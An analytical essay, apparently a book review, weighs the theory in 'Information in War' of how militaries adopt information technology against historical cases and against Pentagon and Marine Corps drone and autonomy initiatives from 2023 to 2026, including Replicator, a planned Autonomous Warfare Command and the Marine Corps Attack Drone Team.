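SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, moved much of the filter room's work to computers. In earlier networks, people had plotted radar returns and decided what to do about them. SAGE could identify an approaching aircraft and direct interceptors toward it while its operators supervised, which is why Jensen and colleagues call it the first digital battle network. The US Air Force sponsored it after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 made air defense urgent, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute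 of Technology did much of the early design.

*Information in War* attributes the Air Force's adoption of SAGE to the open structure of the service, which had been separate only since 1947. SAGE also resonated because it confirmed an existing practice, automating the work of controllers who already guided interceptors from the ground. Resonance was harder to achieve in Britain, where supporters of radar had to overcome a belief in the bomber.

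The SAGE case gets twelve and a half pages, compared with 43 for radar. Venable objected that "Information in War" simply asserts that a new service must have been open to new missions. This is the most damaging of her criticisms, because without separate evidence of openness the chapter shows only that the Air Force adopted SAGE. The service's youth is weak evidence, since the Air Force had won its independence largely on the promise of strategic bombing and so had firm ideas and powerful interests from its first day. A better test would compare SAGE with projects that the young Air Force turned down.

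The chapter also ends in 1956, too early to show how useful the system was. The first SAGE center began operating in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, which interceptors could not stop. SAGE remained useful against bombers, but the book's thesis is about military advantage, which a successful innovation does not necessarily provide.

### The Army and the Marine Corps in the 1990s

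Supporters of the RMA expected precision strike to matter more than massed formations. Jensen and colleagues argue that the idea grew out of debate among officials and officers in several services and countries, whereas many accounts trace it to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment under Andrew Marshall. The chronology supports Jensen and colleagues. Soviet military writers raised the idea in the late 1970s, and many American observers concluded that war was changing only after the apparently easy defeat of Iraq in 1991, according to an article on officers' attitudes toward the RMA.

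Venable offered a possible counterexample in joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. She traced the plan to a white paper by the Army and the Marine Corps, but a paper by two services still fits the claim in "Information in War" that such ideas cross service lines.

The Army's leaders embraced the RMA. General Gordon Sullivan, the chief of staff from 1991 to 1995, wanted to turn a force built for the Cold War into a digital one. Under a program called Force XXI, the Army put computers and data links into vehicles so that crews could see one another's positions on a screen. Sullivan also wanted new types of unit, but progress on those was much slower. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, blame deep-seated interests in the bureaucracy and write that change came but "took another generation".

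"Information in War" also mentions that the Army had to keep forces ready for Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans while it redesigned itself. These demands may explain as much of the delay as bureaucracy does, since an army that is shrinking and constantly deploying has good reason not to break up the units it relies on. Separating the two explanations would require evidence that new units also stalled where deployments did not interfere.

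The Marine Corps rejected much of the RMA. General Charles Krulak, the commandant from 1995 to 1999, cared more about a force that could adapt to changes in war than about adopting the new information technology. Venable remarked that "Information in War" seems to present this as criticism, though it reads more like an accidental compliment. Her remark is fair, because a framework that treats adoption as success cannot account for a leader who rejects a technology for good reasons.

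Krulak was willing to experiment despite his skepticism about the technology. He founded a laboratory for testing new ways of fighting, and in a 1997 exercise called Hunter Warrior it sent out small, dispersed teams with handheld computers to call in long-range fire. Cuomo and his co-authors proposed something similar in 2018, but added armed drones.

Venable also found the chapter a poor match for the others. The chapter itself describes the period's changes as evolutionary, and it does not explain clearly how digital battle networks developed after SAGE. Readers therefore cannot tell how much new technology the two services had been offered, which makes it hard to judge how far either fell short.

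### Arming the Predator

The Predator began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. Its crew flew it from the ground and could watch a target for hours, but someone else had to attack, and the target might leave before a missile or a jet arrived. Arming the aircraft removed that delay. General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, pressed for it in 2000. In February 2001 the Air Force test-fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator, and that October armed Predators flew over Afghanistan.

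According to Jensen and colleagues, a "diverse set of connections across the defense establishment" brought together demand from senior leaders and the knowledge of people who understood the technology. The obstacle was again the culture of military aviation, this time in the Air Force as well as the Marine Corps.

Earlier drones had fared worse than the Predator. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) refer to a long and little-reported history of drones that failed to change the picture of battle as a human endeavor. They add that failures outnumber successes in military information technology generally. The Predator is a useful case because the same service had passed over similar machines before. By 2001, however, satellite links had improved, and the White House and the CIA wanted to find Osama bin Laden. After September 11 the country was also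 at war. Urgent demand from outside the service could have pushed the Predator through a fairly closed organization.

Venable raised three objections to the chapter. It presents the arming of the Predator as a mystery to be solved, though the story was already well known. It concentrates on one aircraft and neglects the global network of satellites, analysts and headquarters that made the aircraft effective. And about 40 percent of its sourcing comes from a single book, Richard Whittle's *Predator*.

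The reliance on Whittle weakens the facts as a test of the theory, though it does not make them wrong. A book about the people who created a weapon is likely to present those people and their connections as decisive. Checking this would have required more material from officials who opposed the project or paid for its rivals. The neglect of the wider network matters more, because "Information in War" is about battle networks and the missile was only the last link in this one.

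### Measuring openness in advance

*Information in War* concludes that AI will do best where varied groups of soldiers and civilians can experiment and challenge accepted ideas about war. Venable welcomed its defense of contrarians but found the conclusion hard to argue with, because hardly anyone would claim that technology succeeds where people cannot experiment. The conclusion is close to a truism unless it specifies how much experimentation is enough and when it should stop. France, by the authors' account, had plenty of experiments and needed someone to choose among them.

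A harder problem is that Jensen and colleagues judged openness in hindsight. Before they described either organization, they knew that Britain had built Chain Home and that Sullivan's reforms had stalled. Even the sign of progress they recommend watching for, creating new command arrangements and entirely new formations, is an early stage of the outcome and not a cause of it.

Researchers could measure openness beforehand, at least roughly, by recording how many months pass between a unit's request for new equipment and its first trial, how much of the experiment budget goes to people outside the branch concerned, and whether officers who specialize in the technology are promoted. *Algorithms at War* already contained one such figure, the number of marines whose jobs focused on unmanned systems. Researchers could also estimate resonance by surveying officers before a system arrives.

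These measures are imperfect, since a short wait for a trial may only mean that the equipment is cheap, and a service can promote a few specialists for show. But a researcher could still use them to find out whether open AI programs change how units fight more often than closed ones, which four cases with known endings cannot settle. The researcher would score a dozen programs at the start and compare them several years later.

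## From scenarios for 2040 to drone training, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Jensen and colleagues proposed a rougher test of whether the American military was changing. They presented it alongside four short stories they wrote for War on the Rocks, one for each combination of structure and ideas in *Information in War*. Each story follows a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, to work in 2040. In the commentary on the first story, they told readers to watch whether the services built new command arrangements and "entirely new formations". If readers saw only "new code injected into old bureaucracies", change would still come, but slowly and unevenly.

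### Four mornings in 2040

In "Fragmented Development", ideas about war have changed but the armed forces are still organized as before. The chairman learns that the headquarters of an entire airborne division is in Africa to oversee a training mission and the hunt for one fringe group. Twenty years earlier she did the same job in the Middle East with a few CIA operatives and special operators, writing code as she went. The armed forces have the software to work in small teams like hers, but they still pass decisions through large staffs.

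"Wild Goose Chases" reverses the problem, as the services set up experimental units freely but use them to perfect old tactics. The Marine Corps has an AI agent compete with an old sergeant at recognizing and solving tactical problems. The agent is faster, but the unit's commander reports that it cannot see "fighting spirit". The chairman thinks this is probably true but only partly relevant. Her own digital assistant talks too much, yet it saves her hours a day. Jensen and colleagues thought this future less likely than "Fragmented Development".

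In "Stagnation", neither structure nor ideas change. The chairman, an old general who prefers to drive himself, remembers a desert trial in which a lance corporal crept up on an automated sentry with a tortoise shell in front of his face. The sentry classified him as an endangered animal and signaled the other sentries to stand down. Jensen and colleagues present the general as nostalgic, but several of his complaints are reasonable, and reformers who ignored them would end up with more systems that fail as the sentry did. Old contracts restrict data sharing, battlefield radio links are slow, and image-recognition software needs pictures of enemy vehicles from every angle and in all weather.

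In "Promise Fulfilled", on which Cuomo was the lead author, both change. NATO uses facial recognition to expose disguised Russian special forces, and its commands use data from drone swarms to send unmanned aircraft automatically to meet Russian intruders. By 2035 Moscow has mostly fallen back on energy blackmail and nuclear threats. This scenario is the least convincing of the four because, as in the warbot scenario of 2018, the enemy hardly adapts.

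The stories are illustrations, not forecasts. The authors gave no odds, except to say that the chance of "Stagnation" was not zero. The test is more useful than the stories because readers can apply it to what the Pentagon has done since.

### Replicator

Cuomo and colleagues cited Replicator, a program the Pentagon had announced in August 2023, as grounds for optimism. It was to field thousands of unmanned systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. An enemy that needed a more expensive missile to shoot down each one would lose more money than the United States. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for the program over three budget years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025).

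By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds; the exact number is classified. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the program's first part, said thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. Part of the shortfall was therefore a delay. The Pentagon did not make its first purchase under the second part, which covers defenses against small drones, until January 2026.

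Some of the causes were technical. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, some systems were unreliable, some were too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of different drones. Other causes were organizational. The systems fitted poorly with existing command structures, and officials told The Washington Times (2025) that turf wars had slowed the work. The book's theory explains the turf wars well but explains little about the technical failures.

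Replicator was also a weak example by the authors' own test. It was a way to buy equipment that the Pentagon meant to supplement its existing ships and aircraft. Two years after the launch, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the services would have to reorganize to use it. Supporters say the program's real success was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. In November 2025, however, the Pentagon called Replicator one of many attempts to "go around the existing system" and said it had not been a template for the current reforms.

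By then the program had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body within US Special Operations Command. Marks (2026), the group's director, told the Senate in March, in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, that the decisive advantage comes from organizing to use autonomous technology as well as from having it. *Information in War* makes nearly the same argument. His example was Rubicon, a Russian unit that has its own funding and procurement, works outside conventional doctrine, and trains its own operators to hunt artillery and supply points behind Ukrainian lines.

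In September Marks described a problem that the paper had associated with interwar France. Experimenting had been easy enough, but nobody had yet chosen between the results. Soldiers in a Special Forces exercise were using six to eight unmanned systems, each requiring different skills, and Marks wanted the force to settle on one or two.

Money may now be the larger obstacle. The administration asked for $54.6 billion for Marks's group in fiscal 2027, up from $226 million the year before. All but $1 billion of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). In late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The $1 billion outside that bill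 would still be more than four times the previous year's budget.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon's most direct answer to the authors' test is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. The military's drone work is now scattered across the services and several joint offices. The plan would put it under one four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities", so that the people who use drones could work directly with those who design and buy them. Each service would also set up its own component of the command. New commands are rare, and the last was Space Command in 2019, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026).

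Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth also announced new military specialties for autonomous systems in every service. These specialties may matter as much as the headquarters. *Algorithms at War* had noted that few marines held such jobs, and officers have little reason to specialize in a field that offers no career.

The command does not exist yet. A November 30 memorandum obtained by DefenseScoop gives its planners until January 7, 2027, to send the president a nominee for commander and until October 1, 2027, to begin operations. A new combatant command needs legislation, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass it. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder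 Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) notes that the start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill.

If the plan survives, it will meet the half of the test that concerns command arrangements, but it may not produce new fighting formations. A large headquarters can also slow things down, as the chairman in "Fragmented Development" complains. The Air & Space Forces Association objected to an earlier Senate proposal for a similar command, arguing that it "would greatly complicate" the development, purchase and use of unmanned systems. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*, officials have long disagreed about whether to centralize a young technology and later return it to the services, or to keep a separate command permanently. Hegseth had already put most drone programs under a single portfolio manager in June. The command would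 be the third central drone organization the Pentagon has announced in little more than a year, which makes it hard to tell lasting change from reshuffling.

### The Marine Corps Attack Drone Team

In July 2024 Cuomo left the Pentagon's policy office to take command of Weapons Training Battalion at Quantico, Virginia, the home of the Marine Corps Shooting Team. On January 3, 2025, the generals in charge of Training Command and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory established the Marine Corps Attack Drone Team and placed it in his battalion. That summer the team had 12 members, whose job was to learn to fight with armed first-person-view (FPV) drones and then teach the rest of the Corps.

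These drones give a rifle squad a weapon that reaches up to 20 kilometers for less than $5,000, according to *Marine Corps Launches Attack Drone Team* (Barker, 2025). That is about 25 times the effective range of a rifle. The team began nearly three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Cuomo told reporters in July 2025 that the Corps was still behind where it needed to be.

The Corps started with specialists instead of sending drones straight to infantry battalions and letting each work out how to use them. "Someone has got to be the best in any organization," Cuomo said in April 2025 to explain the choice, "and then have the best knowledge to teach it." He told Schogol (2025), in *Marine Corps stands up 'attack drone team' to take lessons from Ukraine*, that the Corps had not yet settled what tasks a drone pilot should be able to perform, in what conditions and to what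 standard.

Cuomo took marksmanship as his model. He said that marines were poor shots at the start of the 20th century, so the commandant created a shooting team, and the Corps became good at shooting. The comparison supports having a team of experts, but a drone pilot's skills change faster than a rifleman's. The drone team started with radio-controlled drones in February 2025 and in July added drones steered through a fiber-optic cable, which are thought to be immune to jamming. By Cuomo's account, the fiber-optic drones had a range of about 15 miles, compared with a few miles for the radio models, and cost much less. He expected to keep revising the manual as the war in Ukraine changed.

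A person flies an FPV drone, so the team's work has only a limited connection to AI. Barker mentions AI-enabled flight control as one of several options for the team's first outside competition. The marines also tried Sky Node, software used by Ukrainian forces that lets a drone lock onto a target much as a Javelin missile does, according to Defense One's *How the Marines' attack drone team is defining UAV warfare*. The pilot still chooses the target, but the lock could help if jamming cut the pilot's link in the last seconds of an attack.

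### From 12 marines to the whole Corps

By August 2025 the Corps had issued a 90-page handbook on using the drones in combat. In September the team went to Florida for the Drone Crucible, a contest with other American units that included close-quarters fighting, long-range strikes and flying through interference. The team's marines also joined Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in a combined FPV attack, attacking one after another. The team won an award for its contribution to the event.

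The Corps' own competitions were also training courses. At the first, in Quantico that November, the team set out to certify about 20 marines as operators, some of them from the school that trains every new Marine officer. Those marines would then help train hundreds of lieutenants over the next few years, according to Nix (2025), in *MCADT receives Commander's Intent for Drone Dominance Award*. More competitions followed in Okinawa in December and Hawaii in March. Training instructors this way spreads a skill efficiently if they are good, but they will also pass on any mistakes.

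In late December the Corps turned the method into a service-wide program with six pilot courses and eight certifications. Seven organizations became regional training hubs, and Cuomo's battalion, as the interim central hub, set the standards for all of them. Marines who already had the skills could apply for certification based on their experience. The Quantico and Okinawa competitions had certified only 19 operators, and the team had helped certify another 14 in a Marine expeditionary unit, according to Nix (2025), in *Marine Corps launches new drone training program*. The Corps planned to certify hundreds more within months and to equip all its infantry and reconnaissance battalions and littoral combat teams by May 2026.

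At an exposition in Washington on April 30, 2026, Cuomo said of October 2025, "We had zero FPV attack drones in the United States." He then said, "We have over 3,500 right now." The zero cannot be literal, because his own team had been flying them since February 2025. He probably meant drones in the hands of ordinary units. He also reported that on April 27, during Exercise Balikatan in the Philippines, marines had carried out the first FPV attack drone strike by American joint forces in the region. The strike took place at a live-fire event, so it showed that marines could bring the weapon to the western Pacific and use it there, but not how they would do against an enemy who was jamming them or shooting back.

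Divided evenly among the 21 infantry battalions in the Corps' plans, 3,500 drones would come to about 167 each. But marines use up FPV attack drones like ammunition, in training as well as in war. Observers have estimated that Ukraine uses as many as 10,000 cheap unmanned systems a month, and at that rate the Corps' whole stock would last about ten days. Marine Corps Times reported that the Pentagon wants more than 300,000 small attack drones by 2028 under a $1 billion program, which works out to roughly $3,300 each. American law makes that price harder to reach by barring the military from buying drones with Chinese-made cameras, radios or flight controllers.

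The number of trained operators is a better measure of progress than the number of drones, but the Corps has not published a comparable figure for the spring of 2026. It is also unclear whether every battalion met the May target. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the armed forces as a whole for the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to training and doctrine, but does not single out the Marine Corps. Judging by these dates, the Corps went from a 12-member team to a service-wide program in under a year.

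### Drones in rifle squads

In 2023 Cuomo and his co-authors warned against repeating what some armies did between the world wars, when they added tanks to infantry platoons instead of creating armored formations. Cuomo's own drone project fares worse by that standard than it did with the appropriators. He said in 2025 that the drones would go to infantry squads, to a precision-fires section in the redesigned infantry battalion, and very likely to its scout platoon. The section is a modest change in structure, but the Corps has formed nothing like the warbot company.

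There are good reasons for this order of events. In 2018 Cuomo and his co-authors had designed a unit around weapons that hardly any marines had used. A service that first trains several hundred operators will know much more about how many drones a unit can manage, how to supply them and who should command the unit. The test also allows for this order, since Cuomo and his co-authors treated field experiments as a step toward new units. But operators in rifle squads will mostly learn to support rifle squads, and the case for a different kind of unit may never come up.

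"Wild Goose Chases" treats the belief that every marine is a rifleman as an obstacle, describing a commandant who ruins a promising program by insisting on it. Cuomo also made use of this belief at Quantico, where he attached drones to the Corps' marksmanship competitions and presented them as another precision weapon. This probably made drones easier for marines to accept, and is a clear case of what the book calls resonance. Presenting drones this way also directs attention to the pilot and the target, and away from the rest of the battle network.

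The Corps has since made the training permanent. In July 2026 it announced a Robotics Integration Group at Twentynine Palms, California, to turn tested tactics into standard courses for the regional hubs. It also created a Counter Drone Team alongside the Attack Drone Team at Quantico, according to Infante (2026), in *TECOM establishes Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group and Counter Drone Team*. Both new organizations train marines rather than fight.

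Cuomo had left by then. According to a note with Cuomo, Pearsoll and colleagues' podcast *How a Team of Marines Built the Corps' FPV Drone Training Program* (2026), published on July 1, he had given up command and was on his way to his next assignment. That assignment is not publicly known. Colonel Charles Anklam III now commands the battalion.
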